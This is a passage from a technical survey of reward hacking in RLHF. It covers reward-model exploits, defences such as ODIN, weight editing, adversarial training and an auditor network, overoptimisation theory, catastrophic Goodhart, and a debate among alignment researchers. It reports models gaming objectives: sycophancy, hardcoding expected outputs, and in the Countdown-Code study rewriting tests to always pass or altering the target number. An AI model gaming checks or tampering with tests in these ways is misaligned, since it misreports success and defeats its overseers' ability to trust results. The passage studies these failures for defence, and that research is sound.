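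*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used ODIN as a baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened the average response of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 142 to 341 tokens. With ODIN, the average was 192, and the responses matched reference summaries slightly better. This was a stronger test than a fixed set of inputs because the policy was optimised against the ODIN reward model, but nobody searched for other exploits of that model.

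Removing one cue can make a policy rely on another. Suppose that, among the reference model's responses, length and expressed confidence are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, since caveats take up words. If the reward is $a$ times length plus $b$ times confidence, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ shifts the two averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{length}}=\frac{a-0.5\,b}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}}=\frac{b-0.5\,a}{\beta}.$$

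With $a=b=\beta=1$, both rise by 0.5. If the developer sets $a$ to zero, length instead falls by 0.5 and confidence rises by 1. Length no longer affects the score, as intended, but confidence drifts twice as far. With a correlation of +0.5, the same correction would have reduced the drift in confidence from 1.5 to 1, so the effect on confidence depends on how the cues are correlated.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, observed such a shift in a real policy. They subtracted 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from a reward model's score and trained a small Llama model on the adjusted score. The model's responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The penalty was harsh, though, and a milder one might do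 less damage. Cutting 200 tokens gained 8 or 16 points, while GPT-5's answers averaged about 17 points when Zhang and colleagues scored them with the same reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another cue or makes the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. Testers can tell these outcomes apart by training a policy on the corrected reward, then measuring its true reward and several features of what it writes. None of the 30 published corrections that the paper surveys comes with all the evidence this requires.

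Developers can weaken many cues at once by training on mismatched prompts and responses. RRM (Tianqi Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds, at no labelling cost, training pairs in which one response answers a different prompt. A long, polite and well-formatted answer to the wrong question should lose to a plain answer to the right one, so the network cannot fit these pairs by rewarding length or polish. These pairs resemble the random comparison examples that rivalled patching in experiments by Bukharin and colleagues. But they teach the network only to check relevance, so flattery or a confident mistake on the right topic may still score highly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that the RRM paper tested neither resistance to attacks nor the effect on later policy training.

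Causal augmentation changes one property of a response at a time. If a program introduces a factual error without changing the style, the altered version becomes the rejected response. If it changes only the style, the two versions should get equal scores, as in the paraphrase training of Wu and colleagues. Someone must first decide which properties matter, and the program must be able to change one without changing the others. Preference data alone cannot establish which properties matter, because many accounts of what labellers care about fit the same choices.

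### Editing the scoring vector

Developers can also remove a cue from a finished reward model without retraining it. The final layer of most reward models computes the score as $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the vector of activations for a response and $w$ a fixed vector of weights. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only $w$. For each known type of exploit, they take pairs in which the model scores a bad response above a good one, and average the difference between the two activation vectors. These averages span a small subspace. With $P$ for the projection onto it, the edited weights are

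$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw.$$

At $\alpha=1$, moving along one of these directions no longer changes the score. A larger $\alpha$ reverses the effect, because a shift that used to add 2 points now adds $2(1-\alpha)$, which is negative. The researchers chose a separate $\alpha$ for each of eight reward models, all between 1.10 and 2.50. At 2.50, the same shift subtracts 3 points, so the edited model penalises the cue more strongly than the original rewarded it.

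RewardHackBench, built to test the edit, contains 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one of similar length and structure. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers prepared the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then introduced one flaw into each answer, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. The unedited reward models ranked 68% to 84% of the test pairs correctly. Some did badly on pairs where the flaw was a missing caveat, and one preferred the good answer in only 21% of them.

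Each model's edit targeted the three or four professional flaws that the model handled worst. On new examples of those flaws, average accuracy rose from 62% to 86%, a gain of 24 points, though the paper's text gives the gain as 21.1. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data reached about 70%. On the untargeted flaws, the paper's figures show small declines for three of the eight models, although the paper reports better results for all eight.

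Liu, Bo and colleagues ran only fixed tests. They did not train a policy against an edited model or use one for best-of-n sampling, and they list this as a limitation. In the linear example, if the known exploit's feature pattern supplies the direction to remove, an edit with $\alpha=1$ changes the weights exactly as patching that exploit did. An edit with $\alpha=2$ matches the overcorrected patch, which left an exploit that scored higher than the original one. An edit takes less work than a patch but has the same weakness, because a new search can use the directions that remain.

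### Training on several kinds of attack

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin trained reward models on general kinds of text manipulation and then ran new attacks on each trained model. They altered a training response $y$ into a version $\tilde y$ by making typing errors, swapping tokens or inserting an unrelated sentence. The loss penalised the model if the alteration raised the score:

$$\max\big(0,\;r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

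They also tried paraphrases and PGD, which perturbs the token embeddings rather than the text. The combined training used everything except paraphrases.

Three of the attacks edited a rejected response for up to 512 steps, keeping the highest-scoring versions, and succeeded if the result outscored the chosen response. These searches adapted to each trained model. A fixed test inserted a random sentence into a chosen response and counted any rise in score as a success. The table gives success rates for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

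| Training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Word swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Character and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
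| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on one attack gave partial protection against others, and combining the training methods protected the most. Paraphrase training had made a reward model more consistent in the fixed tests of Wu and colleagues, but here it barely hindered an adversarial search. The language model's word swaps, which no training method included, still succeeded 97% of the time against the model trained with all the methods, though they needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Some of these successes may not be exploits, because the test measured only scores, and a rejected response might really have improved after dozens of swaps.

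Tamber and colleagues then trained policies with 8 billion parameters against the reward models. With a KL penalty of 0.02, a language model judge preferred the policy from the combined reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary one in 39.9%. Policies trained against the combined model also stayed closer to their starting point. Reward model accuracy on ordinary preference benchmarks fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9% for the 3-billion-parameter models. A combined reward model may therefore be a better training target than an ordinary one, even if a long search can nearly always fool it.

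### An auditor trained against a hacker

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A policy called the hacker supplies the examples. It earns reward both for scoring highly and for producing a response that the auditor classifies as genuine, while a KL penalty keeps its text plausible. The auditor is trained on responses that labellers preferred and on suspicious hacker responses. A hacker response is suspicious if it scores higher than the preferred response but the reward model's activations on it did not move in the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one.

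After this contest, the researchers freeze the auditor and use it to train an ordinary policy. If the auditor gives a response probability $A$ of being genuine, the policy receives

$$r(x,y)\,A^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. In one test on high-scoring responses, the auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. At $\gamma=2$, responses with those values keep 79% and 4% of their scores. The formula needs positive scores to work, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would reward a response for looking like an exploit. Since comparisons leave the zero point arbitrary, developers would have to rescale the scores first.

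The next table compares policies built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy is the rate at which a policy abandons a correct answer when a user disputes it, and gaming is the rate at which it passes programming tests by cheating, for instance by hardcoding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Response length | Gaming | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
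| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble, mean score | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retraining on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

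The auditor did better than retraining the reward model on the hacker's responses, which suggests that those examples are more useful for training a separate detector. The auditor's designers ran this comparison, and other groups have yet to repeat it. Protection also carried over unevenly. An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut response length by about half but lowered gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

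Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen auditor can withstand ordinary training because it has already faced a hacker that tried to evade it. The ordinary policy optimised the combined score, so the auditor passed one adaptive test. But they did not train a new hacker against the frozen auditor, which is the kind of attack that beat KataGo after each patch. The reward model and auditor together are still a neural scoring function that an attacker can search for exploits. The method also cannot correct errors that come from the preference data.

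### Reasoning before scoring

Some reward models are language models that write out an assessment before they give a score. This lets them redo a calculation or check a claim step by step, and use more computation on difficult responses. KataGo became harder to beat when it searched more deeply, so extra computation may help here too. But a misleading response can also influence the reasoning that leads to the score.

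Among the experiments described so far, the verifier tests by Huang and Zeng's team provide the closest evidence on whether written reasoning affects how easily a reward model is fooled. A policy learned to fool a verifier that wrote out its reasoning but did not learn to fool xVerify, which returns only a verdict. However, the two verifiers had different training data, and both could compare answers with the correct solution, which a reward model for open-ended tasks cannot do. A fairer test would train two versions of one model on the same data, one that scores with written reasoning and one without, and run the same search for exploits against both.

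## Limiting optimisation and renewing the feedback

The harm caused by any reward model's errors depends partly on how strongly developers optimise the policy for high scores. Developers can limit that optimisation, collect new judgements as the policy changes, or replace the learned score with an exact check where one exists.

### How selection favours errors

Suppose a reward model's score equals the gold reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Among $n$ responses, the largest error is then roughly

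$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}.$$

This gives 3.7σ for a thousand responses and 5.3σ for a million, slightly more than the exact averages of 3.2σ and 4.9σ.

Best-of-n sampling therefore selects for large errors as well as for quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold reward is also normally distributed, the gain divides between gold reward and error in proportion to their variances. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of a thousand responses scores about 4.6 points above average, of which 2.3 are gold reward. When the error has a standard deviation of 3, the best response scores 10.2 points above average, but only 1.0 of those points is gold reward.

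In this simple model, the score exaggerates the gain, but more selection never lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so real reward models must also make errors of another kind. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better among the labelled responses but stop being better beyond a certain length.

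### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against reward models trained on the gold model's labels. They used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward relative to the start followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

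The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. A larger $\alpha$ makes early gains faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes the gold reward start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

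Larger reward models were more robust. As their size rose from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly, while a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all the reinforcement learning runs. The gold reward therefore peaked at a larger KL divergence and reached a higher value. The position of the peak is sensitive to $\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.15$, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at a KL divergence of about 106 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Lowering $\beta$ to 0.125 moves the peak to about 403 nats.

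More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the policy mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from better responses, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

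Training a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, still leads to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

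### How much optimisation the data can support

The same selection argument gives a limit on how much a developer can gain from a given amount of data. Aouad and colleagues assume that the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of the reference can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data impose a second limit, because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which only a fraction $p$ may suit a given prompt. Choosing the best of $2pM$ responses gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$. Together, the two limits give

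$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Allowing the policy to diverge much further than $\ln(pM)$ nats therefore adds risk without increasing the possible gain. Extra data raises the limit very slowly. If $p$ is 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 100,000 to 100 million raises it from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each. For the smallest type of reward model, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish the two. A straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. For larger reward models, the square-root curve fitted better than the curve in $\ln M$.

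The main reason for using a neural network is that it can score responses nobody has compared, but the theory treats all such responses as unknown. It represents generalisation between prompts only through $p$. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from the reference model and did not train a policy.

### Early stopping and the KL penalty

If the gold reward rises and then falls, developers can stop training near the peak. The peak is hard to find because the reward model's score usually keeps rising after the gold reward starts to fall. To locate it, developers need new human judgements at several points in the run, or another measure of quality that the policy has not been optimising.

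A KL penalty limits the search throughout training. For a fixed reward model, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. With the InstructGPT value of 0.02, each extra point of score multiplies a response's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. A stronger penalty only made runs settle earlier. At the same KL divergence, penalised policies scored higher on the reward model they were trained against, but gold reward did not depend on the penalty. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

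KL divergence is also a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimise, because training can change a policy in many ways that don't affect the score. A KL limit that suits best-of-n sampling may be far too strict for reinforcement learning.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy must move far from the reference to exploit the reward model badly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails if extreme errors in the reward model are common enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

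They write the score as $U=V+X$, with $V$ for the true reward and $X$ for the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0.$$

The proof constructs a policy from the reference model. Pick a very high score $t$ and a constant $c$. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, lower the probability of all other responses slightly, and keep the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. The policy now earns more than $t$ points in a fraction $c/t$ of its responses, so its average score rises by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is approximately

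$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed score, this quantity approaches zero as $t$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, with a light tail, where that chance is $e^{-t}$. In every row $c$ is 10, so the average score rises by at least 10 points.

| Threshold $t$ | Share of extreme responses | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
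|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, 99,999 responses in 100,000 are what the reference model would have written, so the policy is no more useful than before. Choosing a larger $c$ still makes the score as high as one likes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero.

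The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. With the heavy tail in the table, the reference model produces a score above a million once in $10^{18}$ responses. Reinforcement learning cannot reinforce a response it never samples, so it can reach such scores only if intermediate steps lead there. Kwa and colleagues say that training under a fixed penalty is more likely to increase the score and the KL divergence together. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a target value. The policy can then keep raising its score by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may offset the extra divergence by letting its ordinary responses get worse.

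The outlook is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises the true reward without limit, if the true reward has no upper limit. This agrees with the best-of-n example above, where half of every gain was real.

Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. In the paper's example, the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors. The paper gives the average true reward in the limit as 0, while direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. In either case, further selection stops helping.

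### Tails measured in reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous.

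Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used Starling's gradients to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.2, and the Llama model would write it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced this text in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03 points. Ordinary selection would raise the average score far more for the same KL divergence.

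The text had 133 tokens, so each added about 10 nats to the KL term. At that rate, a 2,048-token string of gibberish would add about 20,600 nats, a deduction of 412 points with a penalty coefficient of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by only 26 points, and they had switched the penalty off. With the penalty on, writing it would lower the policy's score. A flattering sentence that the reference model includes once in a million responses would add only 13.8 nats, a deduction of 0.28 points. This estimate combines figures from different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that KL penalties work much better against gibberish than against fluent exploits.

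Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. They think the errors instead depend on quality, since features that fool a reward model may also make a response worse. A stronger search might also find heavier tails. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

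### Bounded rewards

Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed construction by capping the score of each response. If no response can score more than $B$ points above average, giving extreme responses 0.1% of the time raises the average score by at most $0.001B$. Researchers training programs to play Atari games have long used a similar limit, clipping each change in score to the range from −1 to 1.

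A hard cap on the reward, set near the score of a good honest answer, makes the exploit tie with that answer. A KL penalty then favours whichever the reference model is more likely to write. In the linear example with 1,000 irrelevant features, an honest answer scores 2 and the best exploit 8, so a cap of 2 would remove the exploit's advantage, while a cap of 5 would leave it 3 points ahead. The cap has to be set for each prompt, because preference data compare responses to the same prompt and so don't fix a common zero point across prompts. A smooth squashing function such as the sigmoid preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n sampling still returns the same exploit.

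GRPO already limits the influence of outliers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. With eight responses per prompt, a single response can be at most about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, however high its score. However, training still reinforces that response every time it appears.

Capping the policy's average score, by contrast, can encourage catastrophic Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy that has almost reached the maximum through rare extreme responses gains most by reducing its KL divergence to nearly zero. Bounds can also misstate the goal. If a trading program's reward cannot fall below a fixed level, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

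### Fresh labels during training

The methods above keep the policy near responses that the reward model can score reliably. Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes, by asking people to compare the current policy's responses. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system, the policy played and learned while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model retrained on all the comparisons collected so far.

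They also tested a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training, which performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a similar system on nine games. Their fullest version used 500 labels collected before the main training and 6,300 collected during it. They found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model and trained a policy against it without further feedback. Most of their labels came from a program that knew the true game score, so the comparisons were more reliable than human ones would be.

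Fresh labels can also show whether a rare, top-scoring kind of response is excellent or worthless, which a fixed reward model cannot determine in the example of the two possible worlds. Once the policy starts producing such responses often, labellers see and judge them.

Unlike most patching, relabelling uses responses sampled from the current policy, so it supplies good responses as well as bad ones and needs no separate attacker. It concentrates effort on the exploits that this policy has found. The resulting reward model only has to be accurate on the kinds of responses the policy currently produces, so a different policy or a deliberate attack may still fool it easily.

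Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, each round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha-\beta\ln(d/k))$. The total is

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k),$$

which exceeds the result of a single round by $\beta d\ln k$. By this formula, four rounds would reach four times the peak gold reward of one round. The prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

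### Four rounds of relabelling

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such rounds with small models. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy.

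In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round stayed above that level even at high divergence. Gains shrank after the third round, and slight overoptimisation remained with every method the researchers used.

They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

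| Choice | What worked best | What happened with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Train on the data from all rounds | Using only the newest data, or a sample of constant size, helped less |
| Reward models | Use the newest model, trained on all the data | Averaging scores or weights across rounds gave no clear gain with small reward models |
| Starting policy | Restart from the original fine-tuned model | Continuing from the previous policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation |

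Pooling the data also gave the reward model four times as many comparisons by the last round, which would have reduced overoptimisation even if they had all come from the original policy. But training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons still prevented the collapse at high divergence, so the freshness of the labels mattered as well as their number.

The results do not support the prediction that every round adds the same amount. Policies that continued from the previous round came closest to its assumptions, and on average their gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimisation, which left the policy with too little variety to improve. As a compromise, starting each policy partway between the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. This compromise and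 the ensembles both did considerably better with reward models of 160 million parameters, so the ranking in the table may not hold for much larger models.

The experiment also shows why the KL limit proposed by Aouad and colleagues is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. With 1,000 comparisons, $\ln M$ is about 7, but the first policies collapsed only after about 200 nats. Their rule describes how the limit should grow with the data, but it doesn't give a value that works for every training method.

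Like patching, relabelling fails when labellers approve a bad response, and each new round of labels then reinforces the mistake. Rare exploits may also go unnoticed. An exploit that occurs in 0.1% of the policy's responses will appear only about twice in a round of 2,000.

### Tests and exact checkers

For some tasks, a program can replace the learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes a language model trained to reason at length. For mathematics, code and logic problems, DeepSeek used two equally weighted rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward checked the result, for instance by comparing a boxed final answer with the known solution. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags.

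DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for either final answers or reasoning steps in these tasks. It said this was because it had found such models "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning".

An exact checker removes much of what makes a neural score easy to exploit. It gives no extra credit for confident wording or a favoured format, so a policy cannot reach an exploit through many small gains. Its reward also has a fixed maximum, so no strange input can outscore a correct answer. A language model used as the checker is itself a learned scorer and can be exploited, as it was by the policy that fooled a verifier with a single brace.

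A check of the final answer also accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. DeepSeek returned to learned scores where no exact check exists. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later stage of DeepSeek-R1's training added model-based preference rewards for helpfulness and safety but kept rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks. The survey argues that this was feasible only because earlier stages had established the model's reasoning.

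Checkers can also fail when the policy can alter the test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment around an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The language model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can rewrite both. It earns reward if the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, compares the solution with the original problem to determine whether the model solved it.

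Two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning alone, while the other six improved at the task. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. Afterwards, several models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating on 96% of problems, though Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

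That 7-billion-parameter model replaced the test with code that always reported success. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without the contaminated examples changed the target number to one it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues measured the true reward by checking against protected copies of the problem and the test, which would defeat both tricks. Developers can close this loophole by restricting what the policy can edit, without making any scorer more robust.

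Protecting the files does not help when the tests are incomplete. A program can pass three visible tests by returning the three expected outputs and fail on every other input. Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating learned in their arithmetic game carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where they counted such hardcoded answers as cheating. Hidden tests catch these programs if they include inputs that the programs get wrong.

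## Whether safe training needs a robust reward model

Exact checkers exist for only some tasks. For the rest, developers train policies against learned reward models, and no defence tried so far has removed all the exploits. Alignment researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some think training can be safe even if a dedicated search would easily find inputs that fool the reward model.

### Exploiting the overseer as part of the objective

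In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI argues that the weakness threatens most plans for training advanced AI safely. These plans use helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check a main system that will act in the world. The risk that the main system exploits a helper depends on its ability to do so and how much it gains. It gains most when the helper supplies the training signal, because the training objective then rewards exploits directly. The table gives some of his ratings, which he calls subjective.

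| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that trains the main system | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge the main system during training | Medium | High | High |
| Model trained to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Tool for auditing a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation scores well because the training objective only rewards matching human examples, so a strange output gains nothing. However, its performance stops improving at around the human level. Auditing tools are riskier than they look because a developer whose expensive model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again, and repeated attempts select for models that pass.

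The main system doesn't have to be clever to exploit a helper. Many algorithms for finding adversarial examples are far simpler than the networks they fool, and the optimiser used in ordinary training may be enough to find them.

Gleave would call the problem solved if nobody could, in practice, exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if the systems weren't perfectly robust. For example, suppose a reward model for a self-driving car gives 1 point for arriving and −10 for crashing, but mistakenly gives 3 points for circling the block when certain stickers appear on road signs. A policy that learns to exploit this error wastes the passengers' time but doesn't learn to crash.

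He is also more hopeful about training methods that tolerate exploits than about stronger reward models, since years of research on robustness have made modest progress. In one of his proposals, developers train a policy for a while, have people label its responses and retrain the reward model. They then return the policy to its earlier state and train it again. The policy they keep has never earned reward for the exploits people caught, and the reward model only has to avoid rewarding the same exploit twice. Restarting the policy in every round also worked best in the small experiments by Wolf and colleagues.

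### Poor robustness as poor sample efficiency

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in the comments that standard RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model if people keep labelling during training. Developers deploy the policy, so only the policy has to be good. When the policy finds an exploit, people see it among the responses they label and reject it, and the reward model learns from their labels.

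The corrected model still has other exploits, but it only has to score the current policy's responses accurately. Each batch of labels lets developers optimise a little further before they need the next one. On this view, poor robustness is poor sample efficiency, meaning that training needs more labels. Greenblatt thinks that larger models learn from fewer labels and that commercial pressure will continue this trend. He applies the same argument to schemes in which AI systems help people judge responses.

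He also expects the failures to be mild, because a policy that exploits its reward model gives worse answers, which its developer can see and has a strong incentive to fix. In a later exchange, Gleave mostly accepted this for standard RLHF. He wrote that, at worst, the policy would keep moving from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous.

Greenblatt limits his claim to cases where no single mistake does much harm. If one output could cause a disaster, labeling it afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. He notes that a reward model that never gave a very bad output a decent score would be enough to prevent this, because developers could use it to block outputs before they took effect. No published reward model has shown the worst-case reliability that such a filter would need.

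Gleave's main answer is that the difference in sample efficiency could be enormous. The number of labels needed might grow in proportion to the complexity of the task if the reward model generalises well from each correction, or exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. Suppose 30 yes-or-no traits of a response affect the reward model's error. If each label corrects the effect of one trait everywhere, 30 labels are enough, but if the reward model treats every combination of traits as a separate case, people might have to label $2^{30}$ responses, or about a billion. If the number of labels grows exponentially, Gleave says, developers might as well drop the reward model and let people score the policy directly.

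The exponential figure includes every combination, but Greenblatt claims only that people must correct the combinations the policy produces. The worst-case bounds on patching allow both outcomes, because the eluder dimension can grow linearly or exponentially with the number of features.

They also disagree about whether a temporary exploit leaves lasting damage. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour for a while could strengthen a part of the network that works against the developers' interests, and that later penalties might train that part to avoid detection rather than remove it. He has since said that this could go either way and isn't central to his view. Greenblatt sees no reason why brief training on a series of different exploits should much affect how a policy behaves elsewhere.

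Whether safe training needs a robust reward model probably depends on the exploit. A model that learns to submit a single brace has learned little that applies to other tasks, but one that learns to mislead the judge might do so on many of them. Khalifa and colleagues saw cheating spread from an arithmetic game to programming problems. That cheating involved tampering with tests rather than fooling a reward model, but it is a reason to doubt that learning an exploit is always harmless.

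### Agents that aim at the grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks the mistake is building agents that mainly aim to find whatever a grader rates highest. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One wants to do so, while the other wants to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

At first the two children act alike. Then the first child learns that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher when they involve the teacher, so he starts spending time near the teacher at the expense of his work. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger errors in her judgement, each a success by his own standards, while the second child has no reason to look for them.

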